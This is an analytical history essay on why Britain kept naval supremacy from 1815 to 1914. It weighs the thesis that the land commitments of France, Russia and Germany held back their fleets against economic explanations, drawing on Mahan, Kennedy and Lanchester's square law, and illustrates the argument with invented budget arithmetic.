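# European Land Rivalries and British Naval Supremacy, 1815–1914

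## British sea power and Europe's armies, 1815–1914

Britain had the largest navy in the world from Napoleon's defeat in 1815 to the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. For most of that time it also had naval supremacy (or mastery), meaning that its navy was strong enough to use the sea for trade and war and to deny it to any likely enemy. Historians disagree about why this supremacy lasted so long. One answer, the distraction thesis, is that it depended on the land commitments of Britain's rivals in Europe. France, Russia and later Germany had to keep large armies to face one another, which absorbed resources that could have gone into fleets. Britain, protected by the Channel, could manage with a small army.

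### What supremacy consisted of

Governments compared fleets mainly by counting capital ships, the largest fighting ships of the day. In 1815 these were wooden ships of the line. Armoured ironclads replaced them around 1860, and battleships and battlecruisers came later. *The Russian War, 1854–1856* (2023) counts 82 British ships of the line in 1830, and 99 among the other six naval countries of Europe. Russia had 47 of these, divided between two separate seas, and France had 33. Britain therefore had fewer ships of the line than the other six countries combined, but two more than Russia and France together.

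In 1889 Britain formally adopted that relation as the two-power standard, the rule that its battle fleet should at least equal the next two combined. That year the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, asked the House of Lords for £21.5 million to build 70 ships (*Naval Defence Bill*, in Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament). He forecast that by 1894 Britain would have 77 armoured battleships, France 48, Germany 40, Russia 27 and Italy 19. Britain's margin over France and Russia together was again two ships. Only France and Germany together would have more than Britain, with 88, and Salisbury thought that combination improbable. He added that many of the French and German ships were small vessels fit only for coast defence. By December 1893 a speaker in the Commons, also recorded in Hansard, was treating equality with the two next strongest navies in Europe, which he named as France's and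 Russia's, as a settled minimum.

Counts like these are rough, and they include many ships that were not at sea. In 1837 the navy had 78 ships of the line but kept only 17 in full commission. Most of the others lay in harbour without masts, guns or crews. In *When Britannia ceased to rule the waves*, a review of the last volume of Nicholas Rodger's history of the navy, Boff (2024) takes from Rodger the lesson that British deterrence depended less on the ships on show than on the ability to mobilise ships and industry faster than a rival could.

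A fleet also needs harbours. In the extract from *The Influence of Sea Power on History* (1890) that the American Historical Association reprints, the American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan described how long trade routes created a demand for stations along the way, such as Gibraltar, Malta and the Cape of Good Hope. Steam made these stations more valuable, because warships now had to return for coal. Salisbury calculated in 1889 that a foreign cruiser, with coal for about 12 days and a range of 240 nautical miles a day at ten knots, could travel 2,880 miles in all. It had to keep half its coal for the return, so its striking distance was less than 1,500 miles from its base. Most of the world's coaling stations were British, and a navy in command of the sea could watch the few foreign ones. Salisbury had a motive for making distant trade look easy to defend, since an admiral was publicly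 demanding 240 more cruisers, but the geography was much as he described it.

Merchant shipping and money supported Britain's naval ships and bases. Mahan held that a healthy war fleet grows out of peaceful commerce, and that production, shipping and colonies together are the key to the history of seaboard nations. According to Boff, Rodger describes a circle in which the navy protected trade, trade paid for the navy and helped to drive industry, and industry gave the navy better ships.

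Britain had borrowed enormously to beat Napoleon, and the navy shed some 124,000 men between 1813 and 1817. The naval historian Andrew Lambert explains in *Sea Power, Strategy, and Europe* that governments cut manpower because they put interest payments first to protect the country's credit, but that they still modernised the battle fleet. Despite its debt, Britain was already the strongest power. Macmillan's *Taking Measure*, a chart built on the work of William Moul, combines soldiers, military spending, energy use and iron and steel output into one index of the leading states' capacity for war. Britain's share never fell below 26.5 percent between 1816 and 1830, even with its small army.

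### Where it stopped

The navy could not defeat a large army inland. The standard example is the war of 1864, in which Prussia and Austria took the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein from the king of Denmark. The British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, had told Parliament the year before that anyone who tried this would have more than Denmark to contend with. The Danes believed him and appealed for help. Palmerston sent no ships, even after a majority of the cabinet had voted to send the fleet to defend Copenhagen. Cooper and Cooper, in *Dreadnoughts Without Wheels*, argue that this was chiefly because Britain, despite having by far the largest navy, had too few troops to change the outcome, and that the Prussians knew it. A fleet could perhaps have shielded Copenhagen, which stands on an island, but it could not have pushed two armies out of Jutland. The example is complicated by politics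 at home, since Queen Victoria opposed intervention and opinion in the country was divided.

Russia posed the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to a 1988 essay in The New York Review of Books, the navy could not affect Russia's overland expansion across Siberia to the Pacific.

British sea power was more effective against coasts than inland. During the Crimean War of 1854–56, British ships blockaded the Russian capital, St Petersburg, from the Baltic and battered fortresses on the shore, and the peace obliged Russia to demilitarise the Black Sea. Lambert treats the war as a demonstration of what sea power could do to a continental empire. But the allies took the naval base of Sevastopol by a long siege, and Britain, which began the siege with 25,000 men, could not have finished it without the French army.

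British power had limits at sea as well. A weaker navy could aim at sea denial, which means stopping an enemy from using an area of sea without controlling that area itself. Salisbury conceded in 1889 that recent manoeuvres had shown the navy could no longer rely on blockading an enemy's ports. This was one reason he wanted a large reserve of ships. Another was that many of the experts he had consulted thought invasion would become a real danger if Britain lost control of the Channel even briefly. A lost naval battle could therefore be as serious for Britain as a lost land battle was for France or Austria.

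### The continental powers and their frontiers

Europe after 1815 had five great powers: Britain, France, Russia, Austria and Prussia. Britain was the only insular power, meaning that sea separated it from all the others. The other four were continental powers, which share a landmass with other great powers and must defend land frontiers.

France bordered the Low Countries, the German states and northern Italy to its north and east, and from 1815 Prussia held territory on the Rhine. Prussia was scattered across northern Germany, with France to the west, Austria to the south and Russia to the east. Austria's empire stretched from northern Italy to the edge of Russian Poland, and it had to take France, Prussia and Russia into account. Russia bordered Prussia and Austria in Poland and the Ottoman Empire in the south. When Prussia united Germany in 1871, the new state stood between France and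 Russia, with a long open frontier on each side.

Europe's five great powers tried to keep any one of their number from dominating the rest. Political scientists call this balancing. Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank, makes the usual distinction between internal balancing, which is building up one's own strength, and external balancing, which is finding allies. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck advised being one of three in a world of five great powers. Britain generally practised offshore balancing, in which an island power prevents any one state from dominating the continent but does not keep a large army there. For some decades the great powers also settled major disputes by consultation, a practice known as the Concert of Europe. In 1839, for instance, all five guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. The Concert did not prevent the wars of the 1850s and 1860s, which changed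 Europe's borders.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1815 | Allied armies defeat Napoleon at Waterloo. The Congress of Vienna settles the frontiers of Europe. |
| 1848 | Revolutions break out in France, the Austrian Empire, the German states and Italy. Several governments use their armies against their own subjects. |
| 1854–56 | Britain and France fight Russia in the Crimean War. Russia loses the right to keep a Black Sea fleet. |
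| 1859 | France and Piedmont-Sardinia defeat Austria in northern Italy. France launches the first seagoing ironclad, *Gloire*; Britain launches *Warrior* the next year. |
| 1866 | Prussia defeats Austria in seven weeks and takes control of northern Germany. |
| 1870–71 | Prussia and its German allies defeat France, found the German Empire and annex Alsace and part of Lorraine. |
| 1889 | Parliament passes the Naval Defence Act, and Britain formally adopts the two-power standard. |
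| 1898 | Germany passes its first Navy Law and begins to build a battle fleet alongside its army. |
| 1914 | Germany invades Belgium. Britain declares war. |

### The distraction thesis in three claims

Boff takes from Rodger the judgement that Britain's success was mainly the result of a lack of competition. Most historians could accept that, because it leaves open why the competition was lacking. The distraction thesis, which Paul Kennedy and earlier writers put forward in various forms, supplies a reason. It is really three claims:

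- Land commitments kept rival fleets smaller than they would otherwise have been.
- Without those commitments, Britain would not have been supreme at sea.
- British supremacy ended when a continental power could pay for both an army and a great fleet.

People tend to accept or reject these as a package, but each can be true without the others.

The cost of France's army may have limited its fleet without affecting who ruled the sea. If France had disbanded half its army and spent the money on twenty more battleships, Britain might have used its shipyards and credit to build thirty.

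Enmity on land can protect a sea power by keeping hostile fleets apart, whether or not it limits their size. Even if armies had taken no resources from navies, and every rival had built exactly the fleet it wanted, Britain might still have needed its rivals' quarrels. By Salisbury's figures, France and Germany together would have had more armoured ships than Britain, and the obvious reason for thinking they would never sail together was the hatred left by the war of 1870–71.

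The claim about how British supremacy ended is also separate. Supremacy might have ended when a state appeared that wanted both a large army and a large navy and could afford them, even if earlier rivals had built small fleets for lack of interest and Britain would have been supreme anyway. Or land commitments might have mattered a great deal for decades before supremacy passed to a country that needed no large army, such as the United States. Supremacy may not even have ended by 1914. According to Kennedy (2017), in *The sea and seapower within the international system*, Britain outspent every naval rival except the United States before and during the First World War. The cost of maintaining both an army and a navy was certainly growing. Boff notes that *Dreadnought*, the most powerful battleship of 1906, cost eight times as much as *Warrior* had in 1860.

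### Preoccupation and geography

The word "distraction" can refer to a passing preoccupation or a permanent condition. A war, a revolution or a hostile neighbour takes up a government's money and attention for a time, as the revolutions of 1848 and Prussia's seven-week war with Austria did. A land frontier is a permanent distraction, so France had to guard its eastern border even in quiet years, whatever treaties it signed.

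The two explanations imply different patterns in naval budgets. If crises on land distracted Britain's rivals from the sea, their naval spending should have fallen during those crises and recovered afterwards, and British supremacy was partly due to luck or to diplomacy that kept the crises coming. If geography held rival navies back, they should have received less than their countries could afford whether or not there was a crisis. But a fixed frontier cannot by itself explain why a fleet grows in one decade and shrinks in the next. Something else must change, such as the neighbour's strength, the state's wealth or its rulers' aims. German unification is the clearest example, since it gave France a far more dangerous neighbour along much the same border.

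Britain also had commitments on land, in Canada and above all in India, but an enemy who overran these territories would still have had to cross the Channel to reach London.

The thesis is also ambiguous about how strong a cause the land rivalries were. They were plainly not sufficient for British supremacy. The same quarrels among the great powers gave the Dutch, the Danes and the Swedes the same opportunity at sea, but the Napoleonic wars had reduced their navies to a few ships of the line each, and none of them took command of it. Britain also needed its money, shipyards and bases. The serious version of the thesis is that rivalry on land was necessary, meaning that these advantages would have fallen short if France, Russia or Germany had been free to spend on the sea as Britain did. Because that never happened, the evidence for this claim has to be indirect.

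Some scholars accept that Europe's armies were large and expensive but explain British supremacy in two other ways. Lambert argues that Britain shaped the European balance of power by keeping Antwerp and the Belgian coast from any major rival, and by using money, diplomacy and control of the sea to keep the continent stable. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) argue that other powers had little reason to challenge the leading naval state, because sea powers want access to markets more than they want their neighbours' territory.

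## The case that land rivalries in Europe protected British supremacy

### Divided effort

The distraction thesis grew out of an older question about why England, which came late to overseas expansion, ended up with the largest empire. In *The Expansion of England*, two courses of lectures published in 1883, the Cambridge historian John Robert Seeley compared the five states that had competed for the New World. Spain and Portugal had a century's head start, and Holland also began before England. France then competed with England on fairly equal terms for about a hundred years. By Seeley's day, only England still had a great colonial empire.

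Seeley thought that Portugal and Holland were too small to keep up. Spain and France were large enough, and he blamed their failure mainly on having "too many irons in the fire". Spain's kings had acquired lands in Italy and the Netherlands and a dynastic tie to Germany, and they could never raise enough revenue to meet these responsibilities. They fought France repeatedly, the Dutch for eighty years and then Portugal for another twenty-five. Spain lost its empire nearly half a century after England lost the American colonies, but it had no strength left to found new colonies.

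France repeatedly weakened itself by fighting two wars at once. Seeley counted seven great wars between 1688 and 1815, and in most of them France fought England overseas and German states on land, while England usually had one war and one purpose. During the Seven Years' War (1756–63), the British minister William Pitt the Elder said he would conquer America in Germany. He paid Frederick the Great of Prussia to keep fighting, so that France exhausted itself in Germany and left its American colonies undefended. Napoleon repeated the mistake on a larger scale. He wanted to humble England and recover France's lost colonies, but he ended up conquering Germany and invading Russia. Seeley wrote that England had not been "thus distracted between two objects", and so success went to the state "least hampered by the Old World".

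Seeley wrote about the contest for colonies up to 1815, so his evidence can support a claim about later fleets only by analogy. He also warned against expecting any one cause to explain the failures of Spain and France fully. And he overstated England's detachment from Europe. Marlborough and Wellington both led British armies on the continent, and Pitt deliberately intervened in a European war by subsidising Frederick. France was distracted in Germany partly because of those subsidies, which fits Lambert's view that Britain shaped the balance better than Seeley's picture of an island left in peace.

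Seven years later Mahan turned the same observation into a general rule about navies. In *Discussion of the Elements of Sea Power*, the opening chapter of his 1890 book, he wrote that a nation has an advantage at sea if it is neither "forced to defend itself by land" nor tempted to expand that way, because it can direct its whole effort to the sea. Holland was his example of a nation forced to defend itself, exhausted early by the large army and expensive wars it needed to stay independent. France was his example of temptation, since its rulers kept turning from the sea to projects of conquest on the continent, "sometimes wisely and sometimes most foolishly". He thought that these land wars consumed wealth, and that a steadier use of France's coasts would have created more.

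The distraction thesis is easier to defend when a country must guard a land frontier, because it cannot easily choose to have a great fleet instead. If a country merely wants its neighbour's provinces, its weakness at sea is a matter of policy that a new government could reverse. Louis XIV's France was mostly in this position, but by 1871 France faced a stronger Germany across the border and was much closer to having no choice. The thesis is therefore probably easier to defend for the late nineteenth century than for the period that Seeley and Mahan had in mind.

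Some of the geographical advantages that Mahan described had nothing to do with armies, however. France had one fleet in the Atlantic and another in the Mediterranean, and they could unite only by passing Gibraltar, which often exposed them to attack. British ships in the Channel stood between France and the Dutch and Baltic navies, and could meet either force before the two joined. Northern Europe's trade passed close to the English coast. In the age of sail, a westerly gale might drive the British blockaders from Brest to shelter at Torbay or Plymouth, but it also kept the French in port until the wind shifted. France would have faced these disadvantages even without enemies on land, so a historian who attributes its naval defeats to its long frontier alone may overstate the frontier's effect.

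Mahan also did not think that safety on land was enough to produce a fleet. Geographical position was only the first of his six conditions for sea power, followed by the shape of the coast and its natural products, the extent of territory, the size of the population, the character of the people and their government. He called the decline of the American navy strictly logical, because the country's merchant shipping had disappeared and it had no aggressive aims.

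Allan Westcott, who edited the selection *Mahan on Naval Warfare* (1918), records that the German emperor Wilhelm II annotated Mahan's 1890 book and put copies aboard every ship in his fleet. By Mahan's rule, Germany was badly placed for sea power because it lay between France and Russia, but it passed its first Navy Law in 1898.

### The peace after 1815

Mahan and Seeley both explained how war on land drained Britain's rivals, but Mahan's book stops in 1783 and Seeley's comparison in 1815. After 1815 the great powers fought each other much less often, and usually briefly, so the argument needed a different basis.

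The last of Gerald Graham's 1964 Wiles Lectures, published as *The politics of naval supremacy* (1965), is called "The Illusion of 'Pax Britannica'". Pax Britannica, or "British peace", is a common name for the century after 1815, and it suggests that the Royal Navy kept the peace. Graham argued that this gives the fleet credit for a favourable state of affairs in Europe. The navy was supreme while the continental powers were occupied with their own affairs and none made a sustained attempt to displace it.

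The wars of the period support this case on at least one point. Austria, Prussia and France fought each other in 1859, 1866 and 1870, and the British fleet neither prevented nor decided these wars. If the navy could not keep the peace among the continental powers, the general peace may have made the navy's work easier. Britain left most of its battle fleet in harbour in the 1830s, which would have been reckless if it had faced a determined enemy.

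Kennedy (1988) gives the fullest account of why Europe was so favourable to Britain in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. He describes a "strategic equilibrium" after 1815, which all the leading powers supported through the Concert of Europe, so that no state could or would try to dominate the rest. Governments worried chiefly about unrest at home, and Russia and the United States were also busy expanding across their own landmasses. This fairly stable scene, he writes, "allowed the British Empire to rise to its zenith", and it complemented Britain's near monopoly of steam-driven industry. According to a discussion of Kennedy's work in the New York Review of Books, France was less of a threat to Britain after 1815 than before, despite colonial disputes and moments of tension.

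Kennedy and Seeley describe almost opposite conditions, though their explanations are easy to confuse. Seeley describes a France at war in Germany, while Kennedy describes continental powers that were mostly at peace, each deterring the others. These powers still needed armies, since the equilibrium would last only while each kept enough troops to make an attack unattractive, but Britain's benefit came from the stability. Kennedy's account also includes domestic unrest and the settlement of Siberia or the American West, which are not land rivalries between great powers.

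Rivalry on land therefore protected Britain only as long as nobody won. Two exhausted neighbours were no threat at sea, but a single power that had beaten its neighbours could use their harbours, shipyards and taxes, and would need fewer soldiers to guard against them. In the early twentieth century, the British geographer Halford Mackinder worried that geography and industry might let a state of continental size turn its dominance on land into dominance at sea, as Francis Sempa explains in *Rise and Fall of American Naval Mastery*, a 2024 column. Kennedy's 1976 book has a chapter on Mackinder and Mahan. The distraction thesis implies that a balance among the continental powers was good for Britain, and that any war likely to end that balance for good was a danger to it.

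The equilibrium also saved Britain money. In *Britain as Hegemon?*, a section of the 1988 book, Kennedy writes that the mid-Victorians saw no need for a full-scale commitment in Europe, because the continental powers generally balanced one another for six decades after 1815. He doubts that Britain could easily have made such a commitment, because its bureaucracy was very small and increasingly cut off from trade and industry. All-out war would have meant a great upheaval, and even the limited Crimean War shook the system badly.

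Not needing a large army may have helped Britain as much as its rivals' spending on their own armies did, though writers on the distraction thesis tend to count only the rivals' spending. If one power had upset the European balance in, say, 1840, Britain would have had to accept that power's dominance or raise a large army of its own. Britain faced that choice in 1914 and raised a large army.

### Kennedy's economic explanation

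*A Popular History of The Great War* gives the simple version of the thesis, which is that a strong enough navy kept Britain safe because the other powers were constantly paying for "huge armies" and Britain could make do with a small one. Readers often credit Kennedy with much the same view. He would probably agree with most of it, but it leaves out what he thought most important.

According to Penguin's page for *The Rise And Fall of British Naval Mastery* (1976), Kennedy rejected the idea of the British as natural "sons of the waves" and tied their fortunes at sea to their economic growth. The book's entry in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, a guide to writing on naval history, likewise links the navy's decline to a lagging economy. Hostile reviewers included Richard Hough, who disputed the book's claims about 1914 in *Blind eye* (1976). Kennedy still kept to its central idea. In the New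 Statesman (2023), he restated the rule behind his 1988 book, that a great power's military position depends on how productive it is compared with others, and that uneven growth changes their order over time.

In the 1988 book's account, a new technique, such as the long-range sailing ship with guns or the steam engine, benefits some societies more than others. Those societies produce more, so they can more easily pay for large armaments in peacetime and maintain fleets and armies in war. Their forces help them acquire and protect wealth. But a state that spends too much of its income on arms, or takes on more territory than it can afford to defend, weakens the economy that supports it. Because a state's position is measured against that of other states, a country can grow richer every year and still lose ground.

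Britain industrialised first and had the advantage for some decades. In his 2017 chapter, Kennedy wrote that the Industrial Revolution strengthened British power for a time but quickly produced rival naval powers. The challenge came first from France and Russia, and later from the United States and Germany. By the end of the nineteenth century, Britain could also see the danger of relying on overseas markets and raw materials. Kennedy's summary of the chapter does not mention army spending.

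In 1976 Kennedy blamed British decline more on "strategic over-extension", a term he took from the military writer Basil Liddell Hart, than on a single continental power that managed to pay for both an army and a fleet. In the definition Sempa quotes, over-extension means having many defence burdens and obligations "without the corresponding capacity to sustain them". Britain had interests in the North Sea, the Mediterranean, the Caribbean and the Far East, and by 1900 different powers were growing stronger in several of these places at once. Kennedy judged that France and Austria-Hungary were falling behind, while the United States and Russia were moving to the front. Germany was the only west European state that might have joined those two. Japan wanted to dominate East Asia but had no ambitions further afield.

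Of the two later challengers that Kennedy names, Germany fits the distraction thesis well, but the United States does not. Germany was a continental power that became rich enough to try for a great fleet. The United States bordered no great power except Britain, in Canada, so it had no comparable distraction. Yet Kennedy judged that Britain was "in no position to maintain maritime supremacy" against the United States after the First World War. On his account, British supremacy would have been under threat by then even if Germany had built no battleships.

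### How land commitments fit in

Land commitments still have a place in Kennedy's explanation. A state's income limits its total arms spending, and its frontiers strongly influence how it divides the money. Of two equally rich countries, the one with the more dangerous neighbours will usually have less left for ships. A historian can therefore accept both the economic explanation and the distraction thesis, since they cover different parts of the same question.

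In Kennedy's account of the eighteenth century, both finance and geography affected a state's power. Armies and fleets had become so expensive that a country with good banks and credit, like Britain, had a great advantage over rivals without them. Kennedy calls Britain and Russia "flank" powers because each could intervene in the struggles of central and western Europe while being sheltered from them, and he thinks this helps explain why both had become so much more important by 1815. Both used their shelter to expand outside Europe, Britain mainly by sea and Russia mainly by land. A sheltered position therefore gave a state some freedom to choose but did not determine what it chose.

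Uneven growth affects the balance of power on land as well as at sea, which links the two explanations. If France and Germany grow at the same rate and enlarge their armies to match, neither becomes safer or can spare a larger share of its income for the navy. If Germany grows faster, it can hold its frontier with France using a smaller share of its income and spend some of the difference on ships, while France must spend a larger share just to keep up on land. By this reasoning, the industrial growth that Kennedy describes should have made it easier for Germany to expand its navy and harder for France. Russia, which was also growing and had a very large army, complicates the prediction for Germany.

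Enemies on land can discourage a state from building a fleet even when it can afford one. In the ChinaTalk interview *Paul Kennedy on Great Powers*, Kennedy praises Bismarck for presenting Germany as a land power with few colonial ambitions and no naval ones. This made Britain likely to be friendly, or at least not to join France and Russia in a war against Germany. A government with two possible enemies on its frontiers has good reason not to make a third. Naval budgets alone can't show whether a state built few ships out of caution or poverty. Only ministers' correspondence, or what happened when the treasury was full, would show the difference.

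Kennedy also stresses distance. A German fleet was only fifteen or twenty hours' steaming from the English coast, and he wonders whether the British could ever have been comfortable with it, even if Germany had been a harmless democracy. The United States was 3,000 miles away and Japan 8,000. This helps to explain why the thesis seems to fit so much of the century. Britain's European neighbours were best placed to threaten it at home, but they also had armies to worry about. Countries without that burden were mostly too far away to alarm Britain.

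### What should have happened to rival fleets

If land commitments held back rival fleets, naval spending should have fallen, at least relative to army spending, as threats on land grew. It should have risen when those threats eased, for example after a neighbour lost a war or the country gained a strong ally, and when national income grew faster than the cost of defending the frontier.

If this argument is right, France should have favored its army over its navy after 1871, when it faced a united Germany across a frontier it had just failed to defend. Its alliance with Russia in the early 1890s forced Germany to prepare for war on two sides, and should have freed some French money for ships. Russia should have shifted money from its navy to its army whenever relations with Austria or Germany worsened. When Germany decided to build a battle fleet in 1898, its leaders should have felt fairly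 secure on land, or revenue should have been growing fast enough that they felt able to take the risk.

These expectations concern the navy's share of spending more than the amount it receives. A frightened government can raise taxes or borrow, so both services may grow. Russia in 1854 needed both soldiers and ships against the same enemies. Ships also take years to build, so a fleet that appears during a dangerous period may have been funded in a quieter one. A single year's budget is therefore weak evidence, and it is better to compare budgets for five or ten years on either side of a change.

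Some of the predictions are also much better tests than others. Almost everyone expects richer states to build larger navies, and Kennedy's economic explanation predicts this even if frontiers made no difference. The growth of the German fleet alongside the German economy therefore cannot show that the army had previously held the fleet back. The useful cases are those where danger on land changed quickly while national income did not. Prussia's victory over Austria in 1866 and the defeat of France in 1870–71 both altered the military position of several countries within months, before their economies could have changed much.

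How governments used spare money also helps test the distraction thesis. Levy and Thompson argue that other powers had little reason to challenge the leading naval state. If so, a quieter frontier need not have led to more battleships, and the savings might have gone to railways, schools or lower taxes. If that happened repeatedly, the army's needs were probably not what kept these countries from building a great fleet. The thesis would have strong support if ministers instead asked for ships as soon as the frontier was quiet and gave them up when tension returned.

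## How the cost of an army limits a fleet

### The army comes first

The distraction thesis assumes that a government with a dangerous neighbour first pays for the smallest army it thinks could hold the frontier, then spends the rest of its defence budget on the fleet. The army comes first because an invading army can take the capital and end the war, which a hostile fleet can rarely do.

This example uses invented numbers, in arbitrary units of money per year. Britain spends 25 on its navy. A continental rival has a defence budget of 60, but its army needs 45.

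| Invented case | Rival's budget | Army's needs | Left for rival's fleet | British navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 45 | 15 | 25 |
| The frontier becomes safer | 60 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| The economy grows instead | 75 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| After that growth, a neighbour becomes stronger | 75 | 60 | 15 | 25 |

Because the fleet gets what is left after the army is funded, modest changes in the total budget or the army's needs have large effects on it. If the army takes three quarters of the budget, for example, and its needs stay the same, increasing the budget by a quarter doubles the money for ships. If the army's needs then rise by a third, the money for ships falls by half, back to its original level. If the thesis is right, a continental power's naval budget should vary proportionally more than its army budget.

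Britain stays at 25 in every row, although it might have built more ships in response to a rival's. *Weight of Shell Must Tell*, a study of the battle of Jutland (MacKay, Price and Wood, 2016), judges that Germany was unlikely to match Britain's building capacity quickly, especially since its army also needed resources.

### Why a short diversion leaves a long gap

Budgets are annual, but a fleet is the product of many years' budgets. Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2017), in *Sea Power*, a preliminary draft by three economists, give a formula for this:

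next year's fleet = (1 − δ) × this year's fleet + new building

Here δ is the share of the fleet's value lost each year as ships wear out or become obsolete. Suppose it is 5 percent. The rival's spending of 15 a year then maintains a fleet worth 300, and Britain's 25 a year maintains one worth 500. If a war scare on land leads the rival to spend all its naval money on its army for five years, its fleet shrinks to about 232. Thirteen years after naval spending returns to 15 a year, the fleet has regained only about half of what it lost.

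The same delay protects Britain against a rival that suddenly has more money to spend on its navy. If the rival raises its naval spending from 15 to 30, it outspends Britain at once, but it needs about 21 years to build an equal fleet, even if Britain doesn't raise its own spending. If ships lose 10 percent of their value a year, it needs only about ten years. Rapid obsolescence therefore helps a challenger, because much of the leader's advantage consists of old ships. *Dreadnought* was an extreme case. MacKay and colleagues argue that it cancelled Britain's previous lead in capital ships.

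The formula leaves out the time that design and construction take. An Admiralty committee considered a fast, heavily armoured battleship in 1906, but the navy did not settle the design of such a class, the *Queen Elizabeth*, until 1912, and the ships joined the fleet only after war broke out in 1914. A gap in orders also makes dockyards let skilled men go, and a navy that stops recruiting for five years will later be short of experienced officers, however much money it then has.

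### What a lead in numbers is worth

A lead of 25 to 15 may be worth more in battle than it appears. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, derived a rule that he called the n-square law. Imagine two fleets of equally good ships, B for Britain and R for the rival, in which every ship can fire at any enemy. Each side loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing:

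dB/dt = −kR and dR/dt = −kB

Multiplying the first equation by B and the second by R makes the right-hand sides equal, so B × dB/dt = R × dR/dt. B² − R² therefore stays the same throughout the battle, which means that a fleet's fighting strength rises with the square of its numbers. This happens because more guns fire at each ship in an outnumbered fleet, and that fleet must also spread its own fire over more targets.

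If ships cost the same in both countries, and both have spent at these rates for a long time, squaring 25 and 15 gives relative fighting strengths of 625 and 225, or about 2.8 to 1. In a fight to the finish, 25 British ships would sink all 15 of the rival's and lose five. To match Britain through quality, the rival would need ships about 2.8 times as effective for the same price.

The Admiralty's 1906 committee faced a similar choice. The same money would buy four ships of the *Dreadnought* type or three of the proposed fast battleships. By the square law, each of the three would have had to be almost 1.8 times as effective as a *Dreadnought* to make up for having one ship fewer. The committee preferred the larger number of ships.

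Lanchester also used the law to calculate that a country needs about 40 percent more ships if it must split its fleet into two equal parts, too far apart to help each other. Suppose the rival in the example reaches 30 ships but has to keep 15 in each of two seas. Britain's 25 could defeat one half and then the other, and still have about 13 ships. The rival would need more than 35 to be safe. France and Russia both had to divide their fleets, which made it harder for them to spare the ships they gave up for the sake of their armies. But Britain had the same disadvantage when it kept separate fleets in the Channel and the Mediterranean, which is why Lanchester approved of its single Grand Fleet in the North Sea in 1914.

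The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests of the law against records of real battles, including Kursk and the Ardennes, and none could establish it. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, thinks this is to be expected, because battles with good records tend to be strings of small engagements. Kursk and the Ardennes were also land battles, and Lanchester thought his assumptions fitted the sea much better, because ships cannot dig trenches and naval gunners aim at particular ships. In 1914 gunners could hit a ship from four or five miles away, so a whole fleet could concentrate on one target. Sailing ships had an effective range of 1,000 to 1,200 yards, which limited how many could fire at the same target, so the law probably suits the end of the century better than the beginning. If strength rises only in proportion to numbers, Britain's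 lead in the example is 1.7 to 1.

In practice, a fleet that expected to lose would usually stay in port. The stronger navy could then use the sea without fighting for it, which, as MacKay and colleagues point out, gave it most of the benefits of a victory.

### Men and influence

Armies compete with fleets for people as well as money. A large navy needs far fewer men than a large army, so a populous country is unlikely to run short of recruits for both. It is more likely to run short of gunners, mechanics and engineers, whom both services want. Short-service conscription gives an army the big trained reserve it needs, but it works less well for a navy, because a conscript from an inland village may leave soon after learning his work on board. Britain could recruit men who already knew the sea from the world's largest merchant fleet.

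The army also had more political influence than the navy in most continental capitals. Monarchs depended on it to keep order, as the revolutions of 1848 had shown, and a navy could not put down an uprising in an inland city such as Vienna. Generals could therefore defend their budget even when the frontier was quiet. This helps to explain why continental fleets were small, but it weakens the link between fleet size and land rivalry. Continental governments spent some of their army budgets on controlling their own subjects, and they might have kept doing so even if every neighbour had been friendly.

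### A model of naval competition

Koyama and colleagues ask a wider question, which is why one country so often dominates the sea when no country dominates on land to the same degree. In their model, two hostile countries choose the size of their navies, N₁ and N₂. The first country's chance of winning at sea is

N₁ᶿ / (N₁ᶿ + N₂ᶿ)

where θ measures how decisive naval warfare is. If θ is 2, a fleet of 25 has a 74 percent chance of beating a fleet of 15. If θ is 4, it has an 89 percent chance. Armies follow the same formula with a lower exponent, since ships on the open sea have less protection from a stronger enemy. The same lead in resources therefore gives more power at sea than on land, and naval power becomes more concentrated.

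Each country weighs the overseas trade that its navy protects, T, against the cost of the fleet, Nᵝ. Because β is greater than 1, each addition to the fleet costs more than the last. When both countries depend equally on the sea for access to their trade, the best choices satisfy a simple equation:

(N₁/N₂)ᵝ = T₁/T₂

If British trade is worth four times the rival's, Britain's fleet is twice as large when β is 2 but only about 1.6 times as large when β is 3. Costlier ships (a higher β) therefore narrow the gap between the navies, but only while total war is fairly unlikely. When total war is likely enough, the weaker country falls further behind as ships become more expensive.

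The result concerns only β, which measures how steeply costs climb as a fleet grows, not the price of a ship. If every battleship doubled in price for both countries, the ratio between their fleets would stay the same.

The larger problem for the distraction thesis is that the model has no budget limit. Koyama and colleagues hold army spending fixed, and in their equations the cost of the army does not affect the best size for the fleet, so a country could double its army without giving up a ship. The weaker naval power in the model has a smaller fleet because it has less overseas trade to protect or because it can get goods overland. This explanation is closer to Levy and Thompson's than to Kennedy's or Mahan's.

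Their statistics do not settle the matter either. Using data on about two dozen navies from 1886 to 1913, they find in several tests that countries with more "land openness" built less naval tonnage. But the term refers to trade by land rather than exposed frontiers, so a country with friendly neighbours and good railways would score highly.

*Sea Power* (Koyama, Rahman and Sng 2021), the published version, attributes the concentration of naval power to the high fixed costs and heavy capital needs of naval warfare. Fixed costs strengthen the argument that distraction on land weakened rival fleets, because they take a larger share of a navy's budget when the army has left it little. Suppose, in the invented example, that any serious navy must spend 5 a year on dockyards, training and bases before it buys a ship. Britain then has 20 left for ships and the rival has 10, so Britain's lead grows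 from 1.7 to 1 to 2 to 1, or 4 to 1 by the square law.

### Where the arithmetic fails

If the rival borrows 10 a year for ten years, it can match Britain's naval spending without cutting its army budget. At the 5 percent rate of wear, its fleet grows from 300 to about 380, against Britain's 500. The debt of 100 then costs it 4 a year in interest, at 4 percent. Borrowing can therefore pay for a burst of building, but the rival would have to keep borrowing for a very long time to catch up, and Britain, with its better credit, could borrow too.

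The arithmetic also assumes that the steel and labour in a battleship would otherwise have gone to the army or to something equally useful. In a slump, when shipyards are empty and men are out of work, a naval order may divert few resources from other uses, and the government recovers some of the money in taxes. The army and navy compete for steel and labour when the economy is near full capacity, but at other times they may compete mainly for government money.

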